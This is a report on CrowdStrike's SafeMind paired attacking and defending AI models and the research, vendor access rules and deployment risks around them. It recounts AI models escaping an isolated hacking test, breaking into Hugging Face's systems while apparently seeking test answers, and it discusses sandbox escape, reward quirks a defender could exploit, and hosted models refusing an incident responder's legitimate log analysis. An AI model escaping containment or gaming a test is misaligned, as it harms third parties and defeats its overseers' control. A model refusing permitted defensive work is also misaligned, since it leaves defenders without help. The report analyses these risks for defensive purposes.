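### Attack-emulation tools

Caldera is an open-source program from MITRE that automates much of a red team's work. MITRE describes it as one of the first tools to imitate known attackers automatically from start to finish. A central server sends commands to small programs on the machines under test. Each command belongs to a stored technique, such as copying passwords, and can run only if its conditions are met. If a command finds useful information, the server saves it as a fact and can use it in later steps.

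*CALDERA* (Alford, Lawrence and Kouremetis, 2022) describes an adversary emulation platform that stores nearly a thousand techniques and can run offensive and defensive operations at the same time from one server. Its weak point was its standard planners, which worked through the techniques in a fixed order of priority or in stages, so a defender who planted fake passwords could keep the program busy trying them all. Caldera is now an Apache project, and *A Scalable, Automated Adversary Emulation Platform* (Apache Caldera) still lists research on red and blue teams among Caldera's uses.

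MITRE also built BRAWL, which runs games between red and blue bots on a small office network. According to MITRE's *brawl public game 001*, gray bots imitate ordinary users to make attacks harder to spot. NVIDIA's trial of SafeMind had little of this background activity.

Companies such as AttackIQ, Cymulate, Picus and SafeBreach sell breach-and-attack simulation, a form of attack emulation. Their products replay a library of known attacks and report which ones a customer's defenses missed. Frydman, Zilberman and colleagues (2026), in *COHORT*, say that some of these products now have AI assistants to help with repairs, but that none generates a new configuration fix and then replays the attack to test it. Their own system does this, so they have a reason to stress the gap.

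### DARPA's two competitions

In 2016, DARPA, the American military's research agency, held the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest in automated attack and defense. Seven systems spent ten hours finding, exploiting and patching software flaws. Mayhem, from a team with roots at Carnegie Mellon University, won. techyes' *Carnegie Mellon team wins AI security battle royale* reports that Mayhem pulled ahead in round 10 of 95 and won despite breaking down and scoring zero in several later rounds. The contest ran in a purpose-built environment, so it gave only limited evidence of what the systems could do with ordinary software.

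In the AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, the organizers planted flaws in real open-source programs, and the competing systems had to find each flaw, prove it existed and patch it. The rules prohibited human help, according to Trail of Bits (2025), the security firm that came second.

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven systems in the final together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43. DARPA describes the 43 as 68% of the flaws the systems identified, but they are 68% of all 63 and 80% of those found. In the final, the systems also found 18 real flaws in addition to the planted ones, and supplied 11 patches for real flaws. A patch took 45 minutes on average, and each task cost about $152. At the semifinal a year earlier, the systems had found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%.

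These systems operated without human involvement and repaired the code itself, but both competitions dealt with flaws in individual programs. An intruder on a company network may not need such a flaw, because a stolen password and a carelessly granted permission can be enough.

### Learning to defend a simulated network

Research on whole networks has relied mostly on reinforcement learning in simulators. The best-known series is the CAGE challenges, which began in 2021. Participants train a defender for a network in a simulator called CybORG, and the organizers write the attackers by hand (*On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment*, 2023).

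Fixed attackers encourage developers to build defenders specialized against them. *Beyond CAGE* (2022) reports that the winner of the first challenge trained one policy (a learned way of choosing actions) against each of two known attackers, and a third policy to choose between those two. Specialized defenders can score very well in the contest. *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that a winning defender lost an average of only 8.09 points in 100-step games against the harder attacker, when a defender that loses the main server loses 10 points per step. Such scores are little evidence of how well a defender would handle an attacker it has never faced.

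In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) changed the attacker in the fourth challenge and tested the two leading defenders, KEEP and H-MARL, against it. The new attacker took full control of machines faster and kept returning to those it already held to do more damage. KEEP's average loss rose from 187 points to 1,116, and H-MARL's rose from 136 to 843. Not all of the increase is due to overfitting, since a more destructive attacker would increase any defender's losses.

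In *Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics*, Hemberg, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained attackers as well as defenders in the CAGE 4 network. They kept ten attacking and ten defending controllers, played every attacker against every defender, and bred new controllers from the more successful ones. In one version, a language model rewrote the controllers' code. With every method they tried, scores on both sides fluctuated and peaked lower than when only one side learned.

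Good scores are harder to get against an attacker that keeps improving, so the co-trained defenders' scores don't show that they are worse. A fair comparison would test both kinds of defender against a separate attacker that neither had trained against.

Co-training can also prepare a defender for new kinds of attack. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (2026) gives the attacker new actions, trains it to use them against existing defenders, and then retrains the defenders against the newly trained attacker.

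### Language models on both sides

By the time SafeMind launched, several groups had published systems in which language-model agents attack and defend in a loop. In January, *RvB* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) described the one that is probably closest to SafeMind's design. A red agent attacks a web application and reports what worked, a blue agent changes the code, and the red agent tries again. Neither model's weights change. The test application, a pharmacy management system, had ten selected flaws. After five rounds, the defense succeeded 90% of the time, and the red agent's count of successful exploits had risen from five to seven.

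Huang and colleagues also checked whether the application still worked after each fix. When the agents cooperated without the back-and-forth, as many as 60% of cases were false successes, in which the attack failed because the "fix" had broken the service. The red-blue loop produced none. The test was small, covering ten flaws in one application, but the check is a good one. It is relevant to SafeMind because the newer product offers not only detection rules, which seldom break anything, but also patches and configuration changes.

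*COHORT* describes a team of AI agents that responds to attacks by changing a network's configuration. One agent proposes a fix, a second turns it into commands for a firewall, switch or router, and a third criticizes the result. Caldera then repeats the original attack in an emulated network that runs the manufacturers' real firmware. In 1,782 attempts across the whole study, the full team succeeded 46.7% of the time, compared with 10.7% for a single agent with the same model and tools. The researchers attribute about three-quarters of the gain to dividing the work and the rest to the criticism.

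A fix counted as a success if it reduced the attack's progress at all and left basic network connections working, so some successful fixes may have stopped only a small part of the attack. Even with several fixes, the reduction leveled off at 52% of attack steps. Frydman and colleagues used a scripted attacker rather than one that adapts because they wanted any change in the outcome to come from the fix. SafeMind's red agent does adapt, which makes the test harder but also makes it more difficult to tell why an attack failed.

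*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which an attacker and defender work at the same time. The team tried several arrangements, from one defender at a chokepoint to one with full access to every machine. The most effective arrangement reduced the attacker's captures from 100% of the targets to none on networks of 6 and 30 machines. In a harder simulation of a company, the defender cut the number of compromised machines by only 45%.

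The study also tested alias2-mini, a small specialized model from Alias Robotics, the company that led the research. It matched the much larger Claude Opus 4.6 as a defender on the simpler networks. In the company simulation, it spotted the attacker ten times as fast as Opus did, but it failed to change stolen passwords and locked itself out. The attacker took 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender. The results on the simpler networks support CrowdStrike's view that a small specialized model can defend well, at least on narrow tasks, but the company simulation suggests that detections alone are a poor measure of a defender.

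None of these three loops trained the attacker and defender models on each other. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes such training at a larger scale, with an attacking language model and a group of defending models learning together. The defending models became more robust in tests outside their training, but they were protecting themselves against malicious instructions, so the results provide little evidence about defending computer networks.

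### How co-training goes wrong

Two learners can keep beating each other without either getting better. Suppose a defender has enough staff to watch only one of email, remote logins and backups. The attacker learns to avoid whatever the defender watches, and the defender retrains against the new attack.

| Round | Defender watches | Attacker switches to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Email | Remote logins |
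| 2 | Remote logins | Backups |
| 3 | Backups | Email |
| 4 | Email | Remote logins |

Each update beats the latest opponent, but by round 4 both sides are back where they started. This can happen in any non-transitive game, where A beats B and B beats C but A doesn't beat C. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives rock-paper-scissors as the classic case. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) points out that a long series of local improvements in such games can add up to no overall improvement.

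The usual remedy is to keep old opponents and continue training against them. *TStarBot-X* (2020), a study of agents for the strategy game StarCraft II, describes training against saved earlier versions, as well as the "league" of varied opponents that the AlphaStar system used. In the example, a defender that faces all three past attackers gains nothing by moving everyone to backups, because two-thirds of the attacks come from elsewhere. It can catch at most a third of all attacks. If it picks what to watch at random each day, it still catches a third even when the attacker adapts.

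The loop that NVIDIA documented has some protection against cycling, because new detection rules don't delete old ones. Cycling could return if engineers retire old rules to reduce false alarms, or if CrowdStrike retrains Blue Solano mostly on the newest attacks. CrowdStrike's launch release doesn't mention a pool of past attackers.

Overfitting to one opponent is a different problem, since it can happen even if neither side repeats itself. If a red agent always starts with stolen passwords, the blue agent trained against it will learn mainly to defend against that attack. Variety also helps here. In early experiments for *GPT-Red*, the researchers trained against a single defender and found that using several made the attacks more diverse.

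Systems trained in a simulator also learn its quirks. *CybORG++* (2024) lists bugs in the second CAGE challenge, including one that made only certain kinds of break-in reliably lower the defender's score. A defender could therefore score well by stopping those and ignoring the others. In the fourth challenge, the simulator silently discards any order to an agent that is still busy, but it deducts one point for every order to restore a machine, even a discarded one. Rice and colleagues found that these deductions made up 41.4% of KEEP's loss, although the challenge's published reward tables don't list them. A model could learn to avoid useful repairs because of the deduction.

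SafeMind's digital twin runs real Falcon sensors, which removes some of these artificial effects, though not all of them.

### Amazon's system and rival products

By 2025, Amazon was using Autonomous Threat Analysis (ATA), a system much like SafeMind's loop. Its red agents try attacks on isolated copies of Amazon's systems, and its blue agents check whether the existing detection rules catch the attacks and write better ones. Techzine's *Amazon deploys specialized AI agents against cyber threats* says the agents must support their claims with log data and that a person approves each rule before it goes live.

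Amazon's published example is the Python reverse shell, a program that makes a victim's computer connect to the attacker and accept commands. The red agents got 37 variants to work. The improved rule then caught all 64 generated variants in its test and raised no false alarms on one hour of production records, according to ZenML's *AI-Powered Autonomous Threat Analysis for Cybersecurity at Scale* (2025), a summary of Amazon's account. The process took about four hours.

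The production records are an advantage over NVIDIA's trial, but an hour is short, since a rule that causes one false alarm a day has about a 96% chance of causing none in an hour. The example also covers only one technique, and the figures come from Amazon.

ATA is an internal tool, but Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells related products. An AWS executive told Capacity that the company's security agent runs penetration tests on demand and suggests fixes that customers can apply automatically. At the Black Hat conference in August 2026, a month before SafeMind, AWS (2026) presented Continuum, which ranks risks, tests them in a sandbox and fixes them autonomously using frontier models. After the conference, Forrester wrote that many vendors still focused on what to fix, and that products for checking whether a fix worked came more often from startups.

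### What "first" can cover

Amazon already had agents that attack a replica, write detection rules from the logs and test them again. The individual parts are even older. Caldera automated the attacks years ago, and Chakraborty and colleagues had a benchmark for rule-writing agents in March 2026. Kurtz's claim to have the first models built for defenders is doubtful, because Alias Robotics had tested its own specialized model as a defender by April.

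SafeMind seems new in that a large security vendor has trained its own offensive and defensive models as a pair and connected them to the sensors and detection engine its customers already use. The accounts of Amazon's system don't describe specially trained models, although ZenML mentions "adversarial multiagent reinforcement learning". In the launch release, Richardson says CrowdStrike is the only company that owns everything "from sensor to harness to model". That comes closer to describing what sets SafeMind apart than "first agentic system" does, even though NVIDIA built the underlying model.

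SafeMind appears to be the first commercial system of this kind from a major security vendor, based on public information. Its packaging and data are new, which may matter a lot to customers. CrowdStrike could also claim a technical first if it showed that training the two models against each other produces a better defender than training either one alone.

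## Controlling an AI model built to attack

Red Tempest is dual-use because the skills that help it test a network's defenses would also help a criminal break in. A red agent has to find real attack paths to be of much use to a defender, and one that finds them in a digital twin could probably find them in a working network too. CrowdStrike acknowledged the general problem in July, writing that adversaries can weaponize the capabilities defenders rely on.

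General-purpose models usually refuse to help with attacks. Refusals cannot be the main safeguard for Red Tempest because it is built to attack, so CrowdStrike has to control who uses the model, where it runs and what the harness allows it to do.

### Misuse, theft and escape

Someone with access to Red Tempest could misuse it by attacking a network they have no permission to test. That could be a dishonest customer, a single employee or a criminal with the employee's login. Checking the user's identity isn't enough, because security consultants attack other companies' networks with the owners' consent. CrowdStrike would also have to check that each target had agreed. The risk is small while the agent runs only inside a twin that CrowdStrike controls, and larger if customers can run the model by itself.

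The harness sets the agent's permissions, so a thief who copied the model's weights could avoid those limits by writing another harness, and CrowdStrike could not recall the copy. The records from a customer's twin are also worth stealing because they amount to a list of tested ways into a very similar network.

An escape is when the agent acts outside its test environment although nobody wants it to. Vetting customers does not prevent escapes, because they can happen to honest, careful customers. The main protection is isolation, but it does little against a customer who runs the model on their own machine.

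### Safeguards around the agent

NVIDIA kept its trial isolated and recommends that security experts control both the guardrails and the scenarios, but it does not report testing the isolation.

CrowdStrike says on its lab page that the harness includes permissions and safety controls, but it does not describe Red Tempest's. *Secure Agent Harness Execution*, which CrowdStrike published in August, before the SafeMind launch, comes closest to describing them. In it, CrowdStrike says that none of its offensive agents has ever left its sandbox. The company also says that it combines several layers of isolation with human approval for sensitive actions, although some layers may be inactive in a given experiment.

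This is a good record, but its value depends on the number of runs, which CrowdStrike does not give. After *n* independent runs without an escape, the escape rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. A thousand clean runs could still mean an escape rate of 0.3%, or about 30 escapes in the next 10,000 runs. Past runs are also a poor guide to a more capable model, which may find a way out that earlier ones missed.

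### Project QuiltWorks

CrowdStrike plans to offer what it calls "trusted access" to the standalone models and harnesses through its Project QuiltWorks coalition. It launched QuiltWorks on 23 April, originally to help companies handle the large number of software flaws that frontier models were discovering (CrowdStrike, 2026). The founding members were Accenture, EY, IBM Cybersecurity Services, Kroll and OpenAI. The partners assess a customer's readiness, scan its code with models from OpenAI and Anthropic, rank the flaws by how likely an attacker is to exploit them, and guide the repairs.

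Eight more companies, including KPMG, Infosys and Wipro, joined the coalition in early May (CrowdStrike, 2026). Later that month, CrowdStrike added insurers and brokers such as Liberty Mutual and Marsh (CrowdStrike, 2026). In August, it extended the program to small businesses through distributors (CrowdStrike, 2026).

Membership is therefore a weak guide to who will be able to use Red Tempest. An insurer has little need for an offensive model, unlike a consultancy that runs red teams. CRN reports that the standalone access is for partners. That could still be a large group, as CrowdStrike counted more than 10,000 certified professionals in its partner network when it launched QuiltWorks.

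CrowdStrike has not published its criteria for approving users, or said whether it will approve companies, individuals or each planned test. It has not explained how it will monitor use or who can cut off a customer. It also has not said whether customers will receive the model's weights or only use the model over the internet. If they receive the weights, CrowdStrike will be much less able to detect misuse, and there will be more copies to steal.

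The harnesses need their own rules because they also work with other models. A customer who was refused Red Tempest might still build a capable attack system by combining the red harness with an open-weight model.

CrowdStrike has also published no safety evaluation of Red Tempest. Such an evaluation would normally cover how much the model helps an attacker, which requests, if any, it refuses, and how it behaves when it reaches the limits of its environment. CrowdStrike may have evaluated the model privately.

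### How Anthropic and OpenAI restrict their models

In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to only about 40 organizations and warned that the model was too good at finding and exploiting flaws for a wide release, as Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports. Anthropic later extended this program, Project Glasswing, to about 150 more organizations. In June, it released a related model, Fable 5, to the general public. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), Fable 5 blocks some high-risk cyber requests and passes them to another model, Claude Opus 4.8.

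In August, Anthropic gave more companies restricted use of Mythos by adding Mythos 5 to Claude Security, a product for finding and fixing flaws, and said the model would come to partners' tools later (Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026)). In Claude Security, the model returns only certain outputs, such as a flaw or a patch, and rejects requests to carry out an attack. Professionals who need riskier capabilities can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program (eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits*). The current version, Mythos 5.2, is available to vetted security teams and life scientists, who apply through separate programs (Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*).

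OpenAI has preferred to verify more people and sort them into tiers. Its current system, Daybreak, has had two tiers since August. Daybreak Blue covers defensive work such as code review, malware analysis and incident response, while Daybreak Red covers more advanced defense as well as offensive tasks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*. Both require identity checks, continuous monitoring and a legally binding agreement. Since 1 September, every account has also required a hardware security key, a physical device that makes a stolen password much less useful.

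The tiers differ greatly in what the models will do. *Access Restricted to Vetted Partners* reports a test using requests that the standard safeguards nearly always block. The ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol model answered 1.5% of them and the Daybreak Blue version answered about 2%, so joining the Blue tier made almost no difference on these requests. The older GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI had made for vetted defenders, answered 57.3%.

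| | Claude Mythos 5.2 | GPT-5.6-Cyber | Red Tempest, standalone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended users | Vetted security teams and life scientists | Vetted security professionals | Partners in QuiltWorks |
| How users qualify | Application to a trusted access program | Identity checks and a binding agreement | Not published |
| Offensive work | Needs further approval | Allowed in the Red tier | The model's main purpose |

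OpenAI also rates its models' dangerous capabilities under its Preparedness Framework, and it places GPT-5.6-Cyber in the "high" category for cyber capability, one level below "critical". Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the company delayed Astra, a then-unreleased model, after it reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests. CrowdStrike has given no comparable rating for Red Tempest, so outsiders cannot tell whether it needs rules as strict as OpenAI's or much lighter ones.

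Monitoring may be the hardest of OpenAI's rules for CrowdStrike to copy. In April, OpenAI warned that it might limit uses of its more permissive models that it could not see, especially through other companies' platforms (Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*). Security teams often want to keep their tests private, because the records describe their weaknesses. CrowdStrike does have experience with vetted access as a user, since OpenAI admitted it to an earlier version of the program in April. CrowdStrike's *Frontier AI for Defenders* (2026) praised the identity checks and tiered controls.

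### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. It had reduced their refusals for the test and placed them in what it considered a highly isolated environment. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI (2026) says the models were looking for the answers to the test.

The intrusion lasted from 9 to 13 July, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face announced it on 16 July without knowing whose models were responsible, and OpenAI said five days later that the models were its own. Hugging Face found that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials but had not tampered with the public models. OpenAI later found that its models had also used four accounts on other services.

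It is unclear how quickly OpenAI noticed. The company says its security team discovered the unusual activity internally, but Forlini cites a Reuters report that OpenAI did not realize its models were responsible until after Hugging Face's announcement. If Reuters is right, the models were uncontained for days before anyone at OpenAI, which was running the test, knew.

CrowdStrike was one of the outside advisers that helped OpenAI check its understanding of what the models had done. Kurtz was therefore probably familiar with the case when he cited it at the SafeMind launch as an example of defenders lacking frontier AI.

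That is only partly right, because Hugging Face had access to frontier models and tried them first. Its staff needed to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events, which contained real attack commands. The models' safeguards blocked much of this work because, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Forlini identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

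Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and neither the attack data nor the credentials in it left the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have such a model vetted and ready before an emergency, but says it is not arguing against safeguards on hosted models.

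The case supports Kurtz's wider point that defenders need models that will help them. But Hugging Face needed help analyzing an attack, which is closer to what Blue Solano does than to what Red Tempest does. A model that refused to attack anything could have done the same analysis, as long as it didn't also refuse to examine malicious commands.

The failure of OpenAI's isolation is the more important lesson for Red Tempest. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", and most of its actions failed. It kept trying other routes toward a narrow goal, as SafeMind's red agent is supposed to do. Such an agent may treat the isolation as another obstacle to get past. OpenAI's isolation failed even though the company is one of the most experienced AI developers and knew it was testing hacking ability, so a customer running an offensive agent in a hastily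 built twin should not assume that its own isolation will hold.

### The argument over access

Defenders have good reason to want a strong red agent, because they learn little when a weak one fails. A company that cannot get a capable agent to run in a digital twin may have to choose between a realistic but risky test on its working systems and an unrealistic test.

Restricting access also gives AI companies a lot of power over who can defend themselves well, as Axios pointed out in June. OpenAI added Hugging Face to the trusted access program only after the intrusion, even though Hugging Face was a prominent AI platform. A small hospital with one security employee is less likely to have applied in time. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, responded by calling for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language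 models, called the intrusion the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is making software harder to secure.

Another argument against restrictions is that they come too late. Anyone can already download Nemotron, the likely base of Red Tempest, and train it for attacks. Criminals are also using other tools. CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance*, from October, describes a campaign against financial institutions in which the attackers stole data. If attackers already have good models, keeping Red Tempest from honest companies mainly hurts those companies.

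This argument is weaker than it looks, because an open base model has not been trained specifically to attack. Specialized training made a large difference in CrowdStrike's study of alert sorting, a defensive task, and there is no obvious reason why it would help less with offensive tasks. CrowdStrike also has records of real break-ins that criminals cannot download. If it used them to train Red Tempest, a leak would give attackers something that Nemotron does not.

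CrowdStrike also has reason to start with a small group, at least until it knows how capable the model is. It can widen access later if its rules prove too strict, but it cannot take back weights that have spread.

Most defenders may need only the standalone model's findings. CrowdStrike could provide these by running the agent in a twin and giving defenders the results, much as Anthropic limits what Mythos returns in Claude Security. Offering this kind of access widely is far less risky than handing out weights. It would not satisfy organizations that refuse to share details of their networks with outsiders, and these include some of the most attractive targets.

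### Tests that would help decide

The most useful missing result is a measure of how much Red Tempest adds to what attackers can already get. CrowdStrike could test Red Tempest, its base model and the best open-weight alternative against the same unfamiliar networks. It should run the tests with both its own harness and a public one, because a thief might have only the model's weights, without CrowdStrike's harness.

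Comparing Red Tempest with the best open-weight model matters more than comparing it with its base model. Suppose Red Tempest reached its goal in 60% of the networks, its base model in 20% and the best open-weight model in 50%. CrowdStrike's training would have tripled the base model's success rate, but a thief would gain only ten percentage points over a model anyone can download. If the best open-weight model reached the goal in only 25% of the networks, stealing Red Tempest would more than double the thief's success rate, and strict controls would be much easier to justify. The comparison would need regular updating as open models improve.

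CrowdStrike should also test how much Red Tempest helps defenders. It could harden one set of twins with Red Tempest and an identical set with an open-weight attacker, then send a different attacker against both. If the two sets held up equally well, defenders would lose little by going without Red Tempest. If the set hardened with Red Tempest held up much better, that would mean restricting it leaves real networks less safe.

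Records from the access programs would show whether vetting works. The useful numbers are how many applicants a company turned away, how often it caught approved users attacking without permission, and how many honest defenders it blocked or delayed. A low number of caught users could mean good vetting or poor monitoring. CrowdStrike could check which it is by having its own staff pose as rogue customers.

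Containment is the easiest of these questions for outsiders to assess. After the July intrusion, OpenAI began working with METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study the risks of advanced AI, on an independent assessment of how its models had behaved. CrowdStrike could commission a similar assessment of Red Tempest before it gives customers the standalone model.

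## What customers can use, and the risks of automatic changes

At the September launch, CrowdStrike said SafeMind "will operate natively" in Falcon but gave no date or price. Some coverage, including SiliconANGLE's, described SafeMind as already running inside the platform. Mboizi noted the day after the launch that CrowdStrike had not announced general availability, the point at which any customer can buy the finished product.

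Three months later, most of SafeMind is still a promise.

| Part of SafeMind | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Code review by Red Tempest | On sale as part of a service, no published price |
| Agentic Adversary Emulation | Early access since 4 November |
| Both models working inside Falcon | Promised, no date |
| Standalone models and harnesses | Promised to vetted users, no date or price |

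CrowdStrike's latest results don't show how well these products are selling. 24/7 Wall St.'s *CrowdStrike's Record Q3 Overshadowed by $43.9B Zscaler Deal* (2026) reports that quarterly revenue rose 28.3% to $1.58 billion, and that the company added 58% more annual recurring revenue than in the same quarter a year earlier. It attributes that growth to customers moving more of their security to Falcon under the Flex licensing plan. The quarter also ended before Agentic Adversary Emulation launched.

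In a 2025 release about other AI products, CrowdStrike told customers to base purchases only on generally available features, which is good advice for SafeMind too.

### The code-review service

In late November, CrowdStrike's lab page named only one commercial offering, the Frontier AI Readiness and Resilience (FAIRR) service. It starts with AI models scanning a customer's applications for vulnerabilities. Red Tempest lists flaws in the customer's own code and in the outside software that code depends on. CrowdStrike says it uses SafeMind alongside other companies' frontier models, so Red Tempest is not the only source of a customer's list of flaws.

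CrowdStrike's red team experts then confirm which findings are real and rank them by the risk of attack and the importance of the system. In July, CrowdStrike said about 20% of the findings from its own harness were false. At that rate, a list of 500 reported flaws would include about 100 that don't exist.

The last stage is repair. CrowdStrike recommends temporary protections and can send updates through Falcon for IT, its tool for managing computers. Changes to the code itself go to the customer's developers or to a partner firm.

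The service differs from the full loop in almost every respect. It examines source code, so it can find a flaw in a payment page but would probably miss an attack that starts with a stolen password and a carelessly granted permission. CrowdStrike's description doesn't mention a digital twin, detection rules from Blue Solano or a second attack to test the repair. People also make the main decisions. NVIDIA's trial tested how well SafeMind writes detection rules, so its results don't show how well Red Tempest reviews code.

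Agentic Adversary Emulation is much closer to the loop, since Red Tempest attacks again after the fix. Alspach reports that customers can get early access through partners in Project QuiltWorks, but doesn't say how many have it, what it costs, or whether the attacks run in a twin or on the working network. Where the attacks run matters most to a customer, because an attack on a working network can do damage even when it is authorized.

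### Using other models

The harnesses also run other models. Kurtz told CRN that it would be "fantastic" if customers got the right outcome at the lowest cost, whether from CrowdStrike's models, someone else's or a combination. The business reason, he said, is that a company "in the token flow" has more ways to earn money. CrowdStrike can charge for the harness even when another company supplies the model.

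It is not yet clear who will get this choice. CrowdStrike's Daniel Bernard told SiliconANGLE that the company would sell the harness separately to teams automating their security operations, but CRN describes standalone access as being for partners.

A customer who switches models would also have to test the system again. The published results cover particular combinations of model and harness, and a different model may write worse rules or misuse a tool. If the replacement is a hosted frontier model, the customer's telemetry goes to another company, and the model may refuse to examine attack commands, as happened to Hugging Face in July.

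### What partners expect

CRN interviewed one person at each of four CrowdStrike partners in the week of the launch. All four firms earn money from CrowdStrike's products or related services, and none of the interviewees described results from using SafeMind.

Bill Fryberger of EY expects SafeMind to help analysts fix problems and make decisions faster. Jordan Hildebrand of World Wide Technology hopes it will free them from building and checking detections by hand. Chris Ebley of Blackwood likes the digital twin and expects CrowdStrike to build it from data the company already has about a customer's accounts, software and configurations.

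Joseph Lentine of SHI sees a chance to sell services, such as helping customers adopt SafeMind, interpret its findings and act on them. But if customers have to pay a consultant to interpret the findings, some of their analysts' work will have moved to another company, and SafeMind may reduce the workload less than hoped.

In November, CrowdStrike announced that EY was building its frontier AI and cyber resilience business on CrowdStrike, had made a "significant" Flex commitment and would bring SafeMind to critical infrastructure. Critical infrastructure usually means services such as power, water and hospitals, where a wrong automatic change could do the most harm.

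### From the twin to live machines

Running the attack in a digital twin doesn't put real machines at risk, but the customer still has to put the protection on them. A rule that worked in the twin may depend on records that the customer's sensors don't collect, or match something harmless that the twin didn't contain.

A cautious security team would first run the new rule over its own stored telemetry and review every match. It would then run the rule on live data, recording matches without alerting anyone. If the matches looked reasonable, the rule could raise alerts for a small group of machines and later for all of them. The team would consider letting the rule trigger an action, such as blocking a program, only after these steps.

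The silent stage takes little effort and catches many problems. NVIDIA's trial had too little normal traffic to estimate how often its rules would fire by mistake, but a working network produces enough in minutes.

### One false match in a million

Suppose a rule wrongly fires on one in every million events, which sounds very accurate. On a network that produces a billion events a day, it gives:

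1,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1,000 false alarms a day

If an analyst needs five minutes to dismiss each false alert, dismissing them all takes 83 hours, a full day's work for more than ten people. If the attack the rule looks for happens once a month and sets off one alert, that alert arrives among about 30,000 false ones. Software can group repeated alerts from the same program, which would help if most of the false alerts had one cause.

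A rule can cause many more false alarms when it goes to many customers. CrowdStrike analyzes trillions of events a day, and an error rate of one in a million would produce a million false alarms for each trillion events.

A test needs about three million harmless events to have a 95% chance of including at least one of this rule's false alarms, and the network in the example produces that many in a little over four minutes. This calculation assumes that false alarms occur at random, but often they don't. A rule that fires on the monthly payroll run will produce no false alarms for weeks between runs, so it is safer to test on at least a month of records.

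### Alerts and actions

A false alarm costs an analyst's time. If the same rule can also act, the cost falls on whoever was using the machine.

| What a match triggers | Cost of a false match | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| An alert | An analyst checks it and finds nothing | Close the alert and correct the rule |
| Blocking a program | Someone's work stops, perhaps halfway through a task | Allow the program and repeat the work |
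| Isolating a machine | Everyone who depends on that machine loses it | Reconnect it, if staff can still reach it |

If each of the 1,000 false matches isolated a different machine, a company with 20,000 computers would lose 5% of them on the first day.

A configuration change can do harm even without a false match. Suppose Red Tempest finds that an old service account can open the design files, and the system removes the account's access. This closes a real attack path, but it may also stop the factory's machines from loading their designs. Running the attack again would confirm that the path is closed, but the system would also have to test whether the machines can still load their designs.

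Stored telemetry is less useful for checking actions than for checking alerts. It shows how often a blocking rule would have fired, but not what the blocking would have broken, because nothing was blocked when the sensors recorded it.

Failing to act is also risky. An alert at 3 a.m. does little good if nobody reads it until 9, and intruders in CrowdStrike's 2025 data took an average of 29 minutes to reach a second machine. When the evidence is good, there is a strong case for automatically isolating an employee's laptop, which can be reconnected within the hour, but a much weaker case for isolating a hospital's main database.

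### The outage of July 2024

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a routine but faulty content update to Falcon sensors on Windows computers. Content updates change what behavior the sensor looks for without replacing the sensor program. Computers that loaded the faulty update crashed, and many crashed again whenever they restarted. Microsoft estimated that it affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Airlines canceled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed appointments. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, had $5.4 billion in direct losses.

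CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. This protected computers that had not yet loaded it, but staff had to repair many of the others by hand.

In its root-cause analysis that August, CrowdStrike traced the crash to a mismatch between the update's rule type, which had 21 input fields, and the sensor's code, which supplied only 20 values. Earlier rules of this type accepted anything in the last field, so the sensor never looked for the missing value. A new rule did check that field, and the sensor tried to read past the end of its list. Because this part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, the error crashed the whole computer. CrowdStrike's validation software had approved the update because it, too, was designed for 21 values.

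CrowdStrike already released new versions of the sensor program in stages, but it sent this kind of content to all customers at once. Afterward it made the sensor check the length of the list, corrected the validator and extended its tests. It also began releasing content to a small group of computers before the rest, and gave customers more control over when and where they received it. A year later, CrowdStrike said the sensor could also detect repeated crashes and switch to a safe mode.

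Like the 2024 update, AI-written rules are small, frequent changes to what a security system looks for, and an automatic check approves them. In 2024, the validator was built on the same mistaken assumption as the update it was checking, and an AI judge can likewise make the same mistake as the model that wrote a rule. The earlier success of several rules of the same type that spring was also misleading.

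But a bad detection rule of the kind in NVIDIA's trial could not have caused the same crash, because those rules search telemetry that the sensors have already collected and don't run in the Windows kernel. An engineer can delete a faulty rule centrally, without visiting any machines. Automatic configuration changes carry a risk closer to that of the crash, because a wrong firewall setting can cut a machine off from the network, including from the system that would send the correction.

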